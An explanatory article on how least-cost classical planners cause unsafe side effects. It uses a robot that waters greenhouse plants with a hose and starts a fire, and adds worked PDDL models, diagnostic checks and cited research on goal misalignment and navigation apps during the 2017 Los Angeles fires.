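# Unsafe side effects of least-cost robot planning: the greenhouse hose example

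## What a least-cost planner does and where the greenhouse example comes from

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a sequence of actions before a machine carries them out. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of the present situation, a list of the actions a robot can take, and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. Usually many sequences would work, so people assign each action a cost, such as time or energy, and a least-cost planner returns the sequence with the smallest total. Changes to the surroundings that people left out of both the goal and the costs don't affect which sequence the planner returns, even when those changes are dangerous.

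Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, illustrate the danger with a robot that does chores in a greenhouse on a person's instructions. The person asks it to water some plants that sit under heat lamps, and expects it to use a watering pail carefully. The robot instead takes a nearby hose and sprays water everywhere, including onto the lamps. The sudden change of temperature shatters them, sparks fall on the plants, and the greenhouse catches fire. The person had never considered this possibility because they did not know the robot could use a hose. Sikes and colleagues explain in a figure caption that the robot chose the hose because it was part of the least costly plan. They give no numbers, but they note that the placement of the tools could have decided which one the robot used, so the hose plan presumably had a lower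 cost because the hose was close.

The story first appeared in that preprint, in April 2024. Sikes devoted a chapter to it in a 2025 master's thesis at Colorado State University, *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, and called it extreme. In March 2026, Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan published the research under the same title in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

The greenhouse example is only an illustration. For the experiments in the preprint and the thesis, the researchers used five standard test domains from the International Planning Competition, in which programs stack blocks, move crates, run elevators, deliver packages and fly passengers between cities. None of the experiments involved a greenhouse, a fire or a physical robot. To imitate a user with mistaken beliefs, the researchers copied each problem and deleted five random facts from the copy's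 starting situation. Sikes points out that the robot's version and the user's version kept the same actions. The experiments therefore left out the kind of mistake that causes the fire in the story, where a person doesn't know about something the robot can do.

### Earlier versions of the concern

Concern about unsafe side effects predates the greenhouse hose example by thirty years. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how a planner could obey Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steam roller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the traffic. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files. "Not all ways of satisfying a human order are equally good", they wrote, and they called for credible and computationally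 tractable ways of making agents avoid harm before anyone releases them. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the best-known example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Amodei and colleagues mainly discussed reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, but their reasoning also applies to planners. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may disrupt the rest for a tiny gain.

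Planning researchers were slow to take this up. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) suggests this is because people usually write planning problems by hand, for one task, and often leave out the symbols needed to represent a side effect, such as a vase in a block-stacking problem. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) adds that the description of the world and the goal were typically developed together, so the goal covered exactly what the description allowed to change. Competition benchmarks still assume complete goals. Klassen and colleagues expect goals and descriptions to stop matching as programs learn their descriptions from data, because the people who set the goals may not know what those descriptions contain.

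### Fluents, states and actions

The greenhouse example needs only classical planning, the simplest kind. Weld and Etzioni list its assumptions: the robot has complete and correct information about the starting situation, nothing but the robot's own actions changes the world, and every action has a fully predictable result.

A fluent is a statement about the world that is true or false and that actions can change, such as "the plants are watered" or "the lamp is broken". A state is the set of fluents that are true at one moment, and any fluent outside the set counts as false. Each new fluent doubles the number of possible states, so four fluents allow 16 states and twenty allow 1,048,576.

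An action has preconditions, effects and a cost. The preconditions are the fluents that must be true, or must be false, before the robot can carry the action out. The effects come as two lists: the fluents the action adds to the state, and the fluents it deletes. Sikes illustrates this with Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a robot arm piles up blocks. To stack one block on another, the arm must be holding the first block and the top of the other must be clear. The action adds the fluents that the first block sits on the second, that its own top is clear and that the hand is empty. It deletes the fluents that the arm is holding a block and that the second block's top is clear. In symbols, an action *a* turns a state *s* into

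(*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*)

which means: take out the deleted fluents, put in the added ones, and keep everything else as it was.

That everything else stays the same is a substantial assumption, which Klassen and colleagues call the frame assumption. It solves an old problem in logic. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, but saying so explicitly takes a separate statement for nearly every pair of an action and a property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* puts the total at almost *M* × *N* statements for *M* actions and *N* properties, so 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000. The usual solution is a default rule, the "common sense law of inertia", which assumes that an action does not change a property unless there is evidence to the contrary. In classical planning, the add and delete lists are that evidence, and a fluent on neither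 list stays as it is.

The default saves a great deal of writing, but it also makes omissions dangerous. Suppose an engineer lists only one effect of spraying with the hose, that the plants are watered. The planner then treats the lamps as dry and intact however the robot sprays. It cannot infer that water cracks hot glass or that sparks light dry leaves. Weld and Etzioni note that their version of classical planning has no general laws from which a program could derive such consequences, so each action's description must list every change the action causes. They concede that this is unpalatable, though standard. In the greenhouse, the planner can plan to avoid the fire only if someone has written the whole chain from splash to fire into the effects of spraying.

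### Goals, plans and costs

The goal specification is the set of fluents that the user asks to be true at the end. Any state that contains those fluents is a goal state, whichever other fluents are true. If there are *n* fluents and the goal specification contains *g* of them, there are 2^(*n* − *g*) goal states. A greenhouse with twenty fluents and the single goal "the plants are watered" has 524,288 goal states, half of all its states. The robot can reach only some of them, but a state with watered plants and broken lamps satisfies the goal just as well as one with watered plants and intact lamps.

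In the basic form of classical planning, a goal lists only fluents that should be true, so a user who wants the lamps to stay whole cannot write "the lamp is not broken" as a goal. Someone must already have added a fluent such as "the lamp is intact" to the description.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is a least-cost plan, or optimal plan, if no other plan costs less. More than one plan can be optimal. The sum contains no term for the state in which the plan ends, so the planner compares plans that reach the goal only by their action costs. It chooses a hose plan over a pail plan if the hose plan costs even slightly less. The broken lamp affects this choice only if somebody changes the planning problem, for instance by adding a goal fluent or raising the cost of the action that breaks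 the lamp.

Planners that don't minimise cost can also produce unsafe plans. Weld and Etzioni worked with a planner that accepts any plan that reaches the goal and meets its constraints, without searching for the best one. If the constraints were removed, such a planner could also return the hose plan. A least-cost planner, however, will always return the dangerous plan if it has a lower cost than every other plan.

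### Side effects and harm

Planning researchers use "side effect" to mean any change a plan causes that the goal specification did not include. Klassen and colleagues test for side effects by comparing the initial and final states. A fluent that is false at the start and true at the end is a side effect unless it belongs to the goal. If a fluent goes from true at the start to false at the end, that loss is also a side effect.

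By this test, "the lamp is broken" is a side effect of the hose plan. The pail plan, which the user wanted, can have side effects too. If the pail started on a shelf and the robot leaves it where it finished watering, then "the pail is beside the plants" is a side effect. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise say that their definition does not distinguish harmful side effects from harmless ones, and that it may not match the everyday use of the phrase.

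The list of changed fluents does not show whether a side effect is harmful. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes side effects ranging from mild ones, which people can largely ignore, to safety-critical failures. Dirtying a rug by pushing a box across it is near the mild end. The paper also points out that a robot sometimes cannot do its task without some negative side effect, and then somebody has to weigh the task against the damage. Whether a side effect is harmful can also depend on whom one asks. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a robot ends its plan still in possession of a screwdriver, which helps with its later tasks but hinders everyone else who needs the tool. Amodei and colleagues note that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

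Many side effects are harmless, but Amodei and colleagues define the term broadly because, they argue, people's surroundings already suit their preferences fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be bad than good. That seems right as a rule of thumb, and it justifies looking at every change. It doesn't help rank the changes, though, and the point of the greenhouse example is that a planner should not treat moving a pail and shattering a lamp as equal.

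Definitions of a side effect also differ in where the change occurs. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* defines side effects in terms of changes to the state, which in practice means the planner's representation of it. In their later paper, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise refer to changes in the real world, because a planner's description can be wrong. If the description of spraying omits the lamps, the planner's final state will contain no broken lamp even if the real greenhouse is on fire. Anyone checking a robot for safety therefore needs the real-world definition.

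### The robot's model and the user's model

The robot's model consists of the states, actions, effects and costs that the robot plans with. The user's model is what the user believes about the robot's situation and abilities. Sikes and colleagues write both models in the same form and assume that they share the same fluents and goal, so the models can differ only in their starting state or actions. In the greenhouse example, the user's model lacks the action of using the hose, which the robot's model includes.

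A user can develop such a gap innocently. Sikes imagines a person with long experience of an earlier version of the robot, who bases their beliefs about the new version on what the old one could do. People who have little experience with robots, or who cannot think far ahead about an instruction's consequences, may develop the same gap.

The instruction was reasonable under the user's model, which included a pail but no hose. Careful watering with a pail leaves the lamps dry, so a warning about them would have seemed unnecessary. A user who knew about the hose might well have given one. The mistake shows only when one compares the final state the user had in mind with the state the robot reached. Sikes and colleagues call the fluents on which those two states differ the goal state divergence.

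Sikes treats the robot's model as correct and only the user as mistaken. On that reading, the robot's model includes the fire, and the planner returned the hose plan anyway because neither the goal nor the costs ruled out or penalized the fire. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise also allow for errors in the planner's own model, so the fire might appear in neither the robot's model nor the user's. The greenhouse story fits both readings, but the user can rule out the hose plan by asking for intact lamps only if the robot's model includes the damage to them. If the model omits that damage, the planner will return the hose plan again despite the request.

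## Writing the greenhouse task as a planning problem

Writing the greenhouse story as a planning problem requires specifying its fluents, actions and costs. Sikes and colleagues give no costs, so the numbers here are made up for illustration. They could stand for minutes of the robot's time. The six fluents are *watered*, *pail out*, *hose out*, *floor wet*, *lamp broken* and *fire*. All are false at the start, and the goal specification contains only *watered*. The robot has four actions.

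| Action | Precondition | Fluents it makes true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a filled pail | none | *pail out* | 5 |
| Pour | *pail out* | *watered* | 4 |
| Take the hose | none | *hose out* | 1 |
| Spray | *hose out* | *watered*, *floor wet*, *lamp broken*, *fire* | 2 |

No action deletes a fluent, so a fluent that becomes true stays true. This is a simplification, since a real robot could put the pail back. Sikes treats watering with the hose as a single action. Splitting it into two actions, taking the hose and spraying, gives the hose's position its own cost. The user's model contains only the two pail actions.

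Planners usually read such descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which researchers created in the 1990s for the first International Planning Competition. A domain file lists the fluents and actions, and a problem file gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL the spray action looks like this:

```
(:action spray
  :precondition (hose-out)
  :effect (and (watered) (floor-wet)
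               (lamp-broken) (fire)
               (increase (total-cost) 2)))
```

The plants' watering and the fire are in the same list, and nothing in the domain file marks one as the purpose and the other as a disaster. Only the goal, in the problem file, identifies *watered* as the purpose.

### Running the search

Six fluents allow 64 states, and 32 of them satisfy the goal. The robot can reach only eight states with its four actions. Four of those eight satisfy the goal, two with a fire and two without.

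Uniform-cost search is a simple way to find a least-cost plan. The program lists the states it has found, along with the lowest cost found so far for reaching each one. It always examines the state with the lowest cost among those not yet examined.

1. The program starts from the initial state, at cost 0. Taking the hose leads to a state with *hose out*, at cost 1. Fetching the pail leads to a state with *pail out*, at cost 5.
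2. The state with *hose out* is the cheapest on the list. It does not contain *watered*, so the program works out what the robot could do from there. Spraying leads to a state with *hose out*, *watered*, *floor wet*, *lamp broken* and *fire*, at cost 1 + 2 = 3. Fetching the pail as well leads to a state with both tools out, at cost 1 + 5 = 6.
3. The burning greenhouse, at cost 3, is now the cheapest state on the list. It contains *watered*, so the search ends and the program returns the plan "take the hose, spray".

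The program can safely stop there, because everything else on the list already costs at least 5 and no action has a negative cost.

The pail plan costs 5 + 4 = 9, but the program never calculates this. It stops before it tries pouring, so it never generates the state in which the plants are wet and the lamps are whole, and it never compares a burning greenhouse with an intact one. More sophisticated planners estimate the remaining cost to speed up the search, and they may examine states in a different order. Any planner that guarantees a least-cost plan must still return the one that costs 3.

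### Why the fire does not affect the choice

*Fire* does not affect the choice of plan, because costs are assigned to actions rather than states and *fire* is not in the goal or in any action's preconditions.

Small changes to the model confirm this. If the modeller moves *lamp broken* and *fire* from the effects of spraying to the effects of pouring, the planner still returns the hose plan at cost 3, which is now harmless. If the modeller leaves the effects alone and raises the cost of taking the hose from 1 to 7, both plans cost 9. Both are then optimal, even though the hose plan still causes a fire, and the planner returns whichever it reaches first. If taking the hose costs 8, the hose plan costs 10, and the robot uses the pail and avoids the fire, but only because the pail plan now has the lower cost.

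A least-cost planner could also include damage as a step in its plan, such as breaking a lamp if that opened a lower-cost route to the plants. The greenhouse model contains no such route, so the fire is only a by-product.

However, the program did compute a final state that includes the fire, so one more line of code could print a warning before the robot moved.

### When the model leaves out the fire

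If the model instead has no fluents for *lamp broken* and *fire*, the search returns the same plan at the same cost, but the predicted final state contains only *hose out*, *watered* and *floor wet*.

No calculation inside this smaller model can reveal the hazard. An engineer could inspect all 16 states allowed by its four fluents without finding a fire, because the model has no symbol for fire. The predicted final state covers four real situations, with the lamp whole or broken and with or without a fire. Someone who read the plan might notice the wet floor, remember the lamps and stop the robot, but they would be using knowledge that is not in the model. A planner that avoids unnecessary changes might reject the hose because of the wet floor, but it would save the greenhouse only by luck.

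The two models therefore need different remedies. The six-fluent model already has the relevant facts but lacks a preference for avoiding fire, so somebody has to add one. With a rule that *fire* must stay false, the planner can no longer spray, and it returns the pail plan at cost 9. The four-fluent model lacks a fact about lamps. Nobody can write the rule for this model because the fluent doesn't exist, and a better search algorithm or a faster computer won't help. Somebody has to get the fact from outside the model, for example from the lamp's safety instructions or a trial with the robot, and add it before the rule can work.

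The most misleading case is probably an intermediate one, in which the model includes *fire* because another task needs it, but nobody listed it as an effect of spraying. The planner then returns the hose plan even under the rule that *fire* must stay false. The greenhouse burns even though the engineer has a formal guarantee that the plan obeys the rule.

### Whether water on a lamp can start a fire

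The spray action compresses the whole chain from splash to fire into one step.

Cold water can crack hot glass because it cools the outer surface faster than the glass underneath. The hotter glass keeps the surface from contracting, and the resulting tension can break the bulb. Venture Lighting's *Correct Operation and Warnings For High Intensity Discharge Lamps* lists direct contact with water as a possible cause of breakage, and warns that a broken lamp may release extremely hot glass and raise the risk of fire. High intensity discharge lamps are common as grow lights, but they are a different technology from infrared heat lamps. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's 2025 safety guideline *Heat Lamps* tells users to keep heat lamps sheltered from moisture and adds that low-quality bulbs, such as those made of thin glass, can shatter. However, its explanation of the danger of nearby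 liquids describes a lamp that falls and breaks, and doesn't mention splashes. A splash could probably break a hot heat lamp too, especially a low-quality one, but the direct warning is about high intensity discharge lamps.

The next step, from a broken lamp to ignition, is well supported. UNMC says that a broken heat lamp exposes its element and can spark dangerously. Hot fragments are a second possible source of ignition. *Possible Failure of Metal Halide Lamps*, a bulletin from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, reports that the inner tubes of these high intensity discharge lamps reach up to 1,000 °C. If the outer glass shatters, hot pieces of quartz and glass can fly into the surroundings.

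It is less certain whether the plants would then catch fire. *Halogen Lamp Testing* (2015), from the fire laboratory of ATF, a US law enforcement agency, reports temperatures of up to 426 °C in the air right next to a floor lamp's unshielded 300-watt bulb. Some dry plant material ignites at lower temperatures. In Pitts's *Ignition of Cellulosic Fuels by Heated and Radiative Surfaces* (2007), one sample of tall fescue, a common grass, began to glow after 235 seconds on an electrically heated plate at 341 °C, while the same kind of grass did not glow at 311 °C. Another batch of fescue burst into flames after 289 seconds at 310 °C in a light wind.

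These samples spent minutes on a plate that stayed hot, whereas a splinter of glass cools quickly. The plants in the story have also just been soaked, so a real fire would more plausibly start in straw, paper or dead leaves that the water had missed. The chain of events is possible, but a model in which spraying always causes a fire is close to the worst case.

The farm-safety literature mostly covers other ways a fire can start. *Fire Prevention and Safety Measures around the Farm*, from the agricultural safety database NASD, calls misused heat lamps a major source of barn fires and says people often place them too close to hay and bedding. NDSU Extension's *Take precautions when using heat lamps for newborn livestock* (2023) warns that an animal that bumps a lamp or chews its cord could start a barn fire within minutes. In Ohio State University's *Managing Risk*, a farmer describes a fire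 that apparently started when a frayed wire shorted, the wires melted and the bulb dropped into dry straw. The farmer noticed smoke on the way in to lunch and put the fire out.

A robot carrying a pail could bump a lamp as easily as an animal could. The pail plan is safe in the greenhouse model partly because nobody listed a collision among the plan's effects.

### What the modeller loses by leaving out links

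A modeller can represent more of the chain with conditional effects, which happen only if a stated condition holds when the action begins. Spraying always waters the plants. It breaks a lamp only if the lamp is hot and unprotected, and it starts a fire only if the power is also on and there is dry material below. Because all the conditions refer to the state before the spraying, the condition for the fire has to include the conditions for breaking the lamp. Classical planning has no events that happen by themselves, so the modeller cannot state directly that a cracked lamp will later throw sparks.

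Making any one of these conditions false prevents the fire. Suppose the robot has an extra action, switching the lamps off and letting them cool, which costs 4. If the user requires *fire* to stay false, the detailed model allows the robot to switch off the lamps, take the hose and spray, at a total cost of 4 + 1 + 2 = 7, compared with 9 for the pail plan. In the original model, spraying causes a fire whether the lamps are hot or cold, so the planner cannot find this safe way of using the hose and has to choose the pail. The resulting plan is safe but costs 2 more than necessary.

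Leaving out a middle link can cause the model to omit a danger. A modeller might write that spraying wets the lamp and that a sparking lamp ignites dry leaves, but forget that wetting a hot lamp can break it. Both written statements are correct, but the model predicts a wet lamp and no fire.

Protective measures need to be modelled as carefully as the hazard. NDSU Extension recommends outlets that cut the power when they detect an electric arc, but a modeller should not assume that such an outlet always prevents the fire. It would do nothing about hot glass, and breakers do not catch every fault. The Ohio farmer believed that the frayed wire had shorted without tripping one. Sikes and colleagues suggest putting protective covers over the lamps while the robot waters the plants, but UNMC warns against enclosing heat lamps because trapped heat degrades both the lamp and the bulb. A cover left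 on after watering could therefore create a new problem, and the model would not show this if the cover's only listed effect was to keep out water.

Even the detailed version has to treat each outcome as certain, because classical planning has no probabilities. For a given set of conditions, the modeller must say that spraying always starts a fire or that it never does, although the truth is surely in between. Without probabilities, "always" is the better choice, because wrongly assuming it adds 6 to the plan's cost each time the robot uses the pail instead of the hose, whereas wrongly assuming "never" may lose the user the greenhouse.

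### Whether cost minimisation is to blame

The original model allows six plans, not counting those that repeat an action or continue after the plants are watered. A planner that ignores costs could return any of these six.

| Plan | Cost | Fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the hose, spray | 3 | yes |
| Take the hose, fetch the pail, spray | 8 | yes |
| Fetch the pail, take the hose, spray | 8 | yes |
| Fetch the pail, pour | 9 | no |
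| Fetch the pail, take the hose, pour | 10 | no |
| Take the hose, fetch the pail, pour | 10 | no |

A planner that picked one of these plans at random would start a fire half the time, whereas a least-cost planner always starts one. If taking the hose cost 8 instead of 1, the least-cost planner would always use the pail, while the random planner would still start a fire half the time. Minimising cost makes the outcome consistent, but whether that outcome is safe depends on the costs assigned to the actions.

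This is also why moving the hose farther away can work with a least-cost planner but not with one that accepts any valid plan. Sikes and colleagues note that wherever someone puts the hose, there is always a plan in which the robot fetches it and sprays the plants. To exclude every such plan, someone has to remove the hose or make it inaccessible.

Cost minimisation is still part of the problem, because precautions usually take time. Walking slowly, aiming the water and checking the lamps all make a plan longer. If the costs measure only time, a least-cost planner will leave out every precaution that the goal and the preconditions don't require. In the table, all three plans that cause a fire cost less than any of the three that don't, so minimising cost favours them in a way that choosing at random would not.

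Minimising cost keeps pointless actions out of the plan, which matters because they can have side effects of their own. Sikes imagines a robot that drives in a circle ten times before it waters the plants. A planner that ignores costs could return this plan because it is valid. It could also have the robot water the plants with the pail and then spray them anyway, at a total cost of 12.

Planners that don't guarantee a least-cost plan are common, partly because finding one can take much more computation. Sikes ran the thesis experiments with a planner called LAMA and designed them not to need a cost-optimal planner. Switching to a planner that doesn't guarantee the least-cost plan would not make the greenhouse safe. Correcting the costs would help more, because a least-cost planner would fetch the pail if the costs included the price of a new greenhouse.

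## Finding out why the plan was unsafe

If the greenhouse burns down, or burns in a simulation, the fault could be in the model, the goal or the user's beliefs about the robot. An engineer has to find out which before choosing a repair, because a rule against fire, for example, helps only if the model predicts the fire.

Klassen and colleagues describe six situations that can lead people to give a planner an incomplete goal. Each situation suggests a check that an engineer could run on the greenhouse robot, though the researchers don't turn the list into a procedure.

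| What went wrong | Greenhouse version | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The user didn't realise the side effect was possible | The model includes the fire, but the user has never thought about water on hot lamps | Show the user the predicted final state and ask whether anything in it surprises them |
| The user misunderstood what a fluent means | The user asks for *lamp intact*, but the robot's camera software counts a cracked bulb as intact | Show the user and the software the same photographs and compare their answers |
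| The user didn't know that a fluent existed | The user worries about fire but doesn't know that a goal can mention it | Ask for everything the user wants in plain words, then look for matching fluents |
| The model has no fluent for the side effect | The model has no symbol for *fire* | Try to write "no fire" using the model's fluents |
| The model's effects are wrong | The model includes *fire*, but not as an effect of spraying | Carry out the plan where a fire can do no harm, and compare the result with the prediction |
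| The user expected common sense | The user knows that water can break a hot lamp, but assumes that any helper would keep the lamps dry | Ask the user why they didn't mention the lamps |

It makes sense to start with the checks that don't need the user. If the model has no fluent for fire, somebody has to add one before the planner can take fire into account. If the fluent exists, the engineer compares the predicted final state with the real one. If the model failed to predict the fire, the action effects in the model are wrong. If it predicted the fire, the goal was incomplete, and the engineer has to ask the user why. A user who says "I didn't know it could do that" needs a warning before the robot moves. A user who says "I thought that was obvious" would probably ignore a longer list of fluents, and needs a planner that protects lamps by default.

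A person should judge the real final state, because the robot's sensors may repeat the model's mistake. If the camera software counts cracked bulbs as intact, the sensor reading will match the prediction and the check will miss the damage.

Several of these situations can occur at once. The four-fluent greenhouse model has no symbol for the fire, and the user may also not know that the robot can use a hose. In that case, adding the symbol would not make the goal any more complete.

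How the model was made affects where to look first. Klassen and colleagues suggest that writing a model by hand may force someone to think about what could go wrong. They also expect untrained users to become more common if learned models spread, and note that generating goals from everyday language may lead people to expect humanlike understanding.

### When a simplified model drops an unlikely outcome

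Sometimes the engineers' model includes the hazard but the planner uses a simplified copy that doesn't. Planning with uncertain outcomes can take a lot of computation, so programmers often keep only some of each action's possible outcomes, such as the most likely one. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a sidewalk that has a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street when moving fast and 0.02 when moving slowly. If the model leaves out sliding, the robot has no reason to slow down for safety. It also has no plan for what to do in the street, so it has to work one out there.

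Suppose spraying in the greenhouse starts a fire one time in ten, and a fire costs *L* in the same units as the actions. The hose plan then has an expected cost of 3 + 0.1*L*, compared with 9 for the pail plan, so the pail plan is better whenever *L* is greater than 60. If the planner keeps only the most likely outcome of spraying, it drops the 0.1*L* term and gives the hose plan a cost of 3, however much a fire would cost.

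An engineer who inspects the full model can easily miss this error, because the fire is listed correctly there. To find it, the engineer can list, for each action in the plan, the outcomes that the full model contains but the planner's copy lacks. A few successful trials don't rule out the error. If each spraying has a one-in-ten chance of starting a fire, five in a row would cause no fire about 59% of the time.

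Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose a planning model that keeps all outcomes in states from which the robot is likely to reach a risky state, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. They counted how often the robot ended up without a planned action in a state where it was unsafe to stop and replan. In simulations of electric-car charging, the average count was between 12 and 20 with the most-likely-outcome model and zero with theirs. The count also fell on racetrack and sailing problems, though one racetrack problem still averaged 17, down from 26. The plans cost at most about 17% more than the optimum, and planning took at least a fifth less time than with the full model.

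The method needs someone to describe the risky states in advance, and it can still miss a serious hazard. In the experiments, the planner used all outcomes only where it estimated at least a 25% chance of reaching a risky state. A 10% chance of fire would fall below that threshold. The threshold is adjustable, but for the greenhouse it should depend on the damage as well as the probability.

### A goal that fits the user's model but not the robot's

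If the robot's model predicted the fire, the user may have chosen the goal based on mistaken beliefs about the robot. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes such cases, in which the goal would have been adequate if the robot had been as the user believed.

The stated goal, *G*ₕ, can differ from the goal the user really has, *G*\*. The stated goal is misaligned if some sequence of actions in the robot's model reaches a state that contains all of *G*ₕ but not all of *G*\*. To apply this to the greenhouse, a modeller adds a fluent *no fire*, which is true at the start and becomes false when the robot sprays. The user states *G*ₕ = {*watered*} but wants *G*\* = {*watered*, *no fire*}. In the robot's model, taking the hose and spraying satisfies the stated goal but not the real one, so the stated goal is misaligned.

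The same test gives the opposite answer in the user's model, where every sequence that waters the plants also leaves *no fire* true.

The definition doesn't depend on costs. If taking the hose costs 8 instead of 1, a least-cost planner uses the pail and the greenhouse survives, but the goal is still misaligned because the hose plan remains possible. An engineer who looks only at the outcome would miss the problem until somebody moved the hose closer and lowered the cost of taking it.

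Much research on misaligned objectives concerns reward functions, which score an agent's behaviour with numbers. People are bad at writing these functions, so unwanted behaviour can come from a badly written one. Mechergui and Sreedharan avoided this difficulty by studying simple goals and actions whose results are certain. The goals could still fail to match what people wanted, because people choose even a simple goal according to what they think the robot will do with it. The greenhouse user would not have learned about the hose by rewriting the goal in a better notation.

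An engineer can separate the two diagnoses by running the planner twice with the same goal, once on the robot's model and once on the user's. In the greenhouse, the user's model yields the pail plan at cost 9, so the goal would have produced what the user wanted in the world they had in mind. The engineer can then fix the problem by telling the user about the hose or by making the robot interpret the goal in light of the user's beliefs. If the user's model also yielded a fire, the problem would be that the user had forgotten something or failed to think through the consequences, not that they lacked knowledge. Mechergui and Sreedharan allow for both kinds of failure, and say that the user in their main example, who asks for tea and gets it made from poor leaves, may have forgotten to specify the quality.

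Asking users whether they have said everything is a poor way to find missing requirements. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that nobody thinks to specify that tea should contain water, because they can't imagine making it any other way. The greenhouse user would likewise confirm that they only wanted watered plants. Asking about a particular fluent, such as whether they would mind a broken lamp, is more likely to reveal what they left out.

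The main difficulty with this diagnosis is that it requires the user's model, which Mechergui and Sreedharan assume the robot already has. They tested their method on 25 benchmark problems with simulated users, and created the users' mistaken beliefs by randomly deleting parts of the action descriptions. The experiments therefore can't show how often real users have this problem.

### Things the user thought were unavoidable

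Users also leave out steps they want but consider inevitable. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, imagine a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre, which they would like to see. They don't ask for this because they think every route goes that way. The robot sends them by metro, so they miss the city centre.

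Tulli and colleagues define a bottleneck as a state that every route to the goal must pass through. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the user's model that the user also wants the robot to visit. The robot finds the bottlenecks in the models the user might have and tries to visit them all. It asks the user only if it can't visit them all.

In the greenhouse, the user's model allows three states: nothing done, pail fetched, and pail fetched with the plants watered. There is only one route, so all three are bottlenecks. The robot can visit them all by following the pail plan, so it would use the pail without asking anything. It would also use the pail if the lamps were cold and the hose harmless, which would add 6 to the cost unnecessarily.

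The diagnosis can also fail if the user's model includes more than one suitable tool. Suppose it included a small watering can as well as the pail. Neither tool would be necessary, and the two routes would end in different states, so the starting state would be the only bottleneck left. The lamps stay whole on both routes, but the definition covers complete states, not single fluents, so the method would find no implicit subgoal and would allow the hose plan. An engineer should therefore also look for fluents that keep the same value on every route in the user's model.

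Tulli and colleagues ran a study with 54 people, but they wrote the false beliefs into the scenarios, such as that a ferry was the only way to a museum. It is still unclear how often people have such unstated wishes in practice.

### Classifying the side effect

The cause of a side effect doesn't determine how urgently someone has to deal with it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* classifies negative side effects by seven properties. Applied to two results of the hose plan, the classification looks like this:

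| Property | The fire | The wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: mild to safety-critical | safety-critical | mild |
| Reversibility | irreversible | reversible |
| Avoidability | avoidable with the pail | avoidable with the pail |
| Frequency: common or rare | common only where hot lamps hang near the plants | common |
| Stochasticity: certain or probabilistic | certain in the model, probabilistic in reality | certain |
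| Observability: full, partial or none | depends on heat and smoke sensors | depends on the camera |
| Exclusivity: whether it prevents the task | does not prevent watering | does not prevent watering |

The severity of a side effect matters most for deciding whether to stop the robot. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar write that engineers usually handle safety-critical side effects by redesigning the model, which needs extensive evaluation before the robot returns to service. They suspect that many side effects are less serious, such as a self-driving car splashing pedestrians, and that a robot could learn to avoid these while it continues to work.

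Exclusivity, meaning whether a side effect stops the robot from finishing its task, helps explain why testers miss hazards. A failed task draws attention to the side effect that caused it, but the hose plan makes *watered* true, so it would pass a test that checks only the goal. Better sensors wouldn't necessarily help, because a robot may observe a scratch it has made on a wall without recognising that anyone minds.

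A negative side effect can occur even when the objective is right. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and refused to move. Users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars' software lacked the information that they could edge forward and startle the birds, which developers later added. A new setting can also expose hazards that earlier tests missed. A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after people began using the machines in Asia.

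### Navigation apps and the 2017 Los Angeles fires

Navigation apps are among the most widely used planners that minimise travel time or distance. In December 2017 the Skirball Fire closed Interstate 405 in Los Angeles, and drivers looked for other routes. Officials said some ended up in burning neighbourhoods under evacuation orders, according to KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017).

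KARE 11 (2017) published the best-documented instance, a USA TODAY reporter's experience with Waze, a Google-owned app. The reporter asked Waze for another way to the Getty Center museum. It suggested back streets through Bel Air without indicating that there was a fire. A police officer was turning drivers away from the route because the road led towards the flames.

The usual explanation is that evacuation had emptied the streets, which made them look fast. In the greenhouse, the planner favors the hose because it happens to be close, which has nothing to do with the fire. In Los Angeles, if this explanation is right, the hazard itself made the dangerous route look faster. A planner that uses light traffic as a sign of a good road would favor routes through the places people had fled.

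The diagnostic checks point to several faults. KPCC reported that nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone, so their data didn't mark any streets as evacuated. Waze could represent closed roads, but its information was late. City transport officials told KPCC that closure reports went through several verification checks before reaching Waze, and Waze said that its maps would show such neighbourhoods as off limits within an hour or two. A closed street could therefore still appear open. This delay doesn't quite fit any of the six situations, because the error was in the description of the starting state, not in the effects of driving. An engineer should add a check for out-of-date facts.

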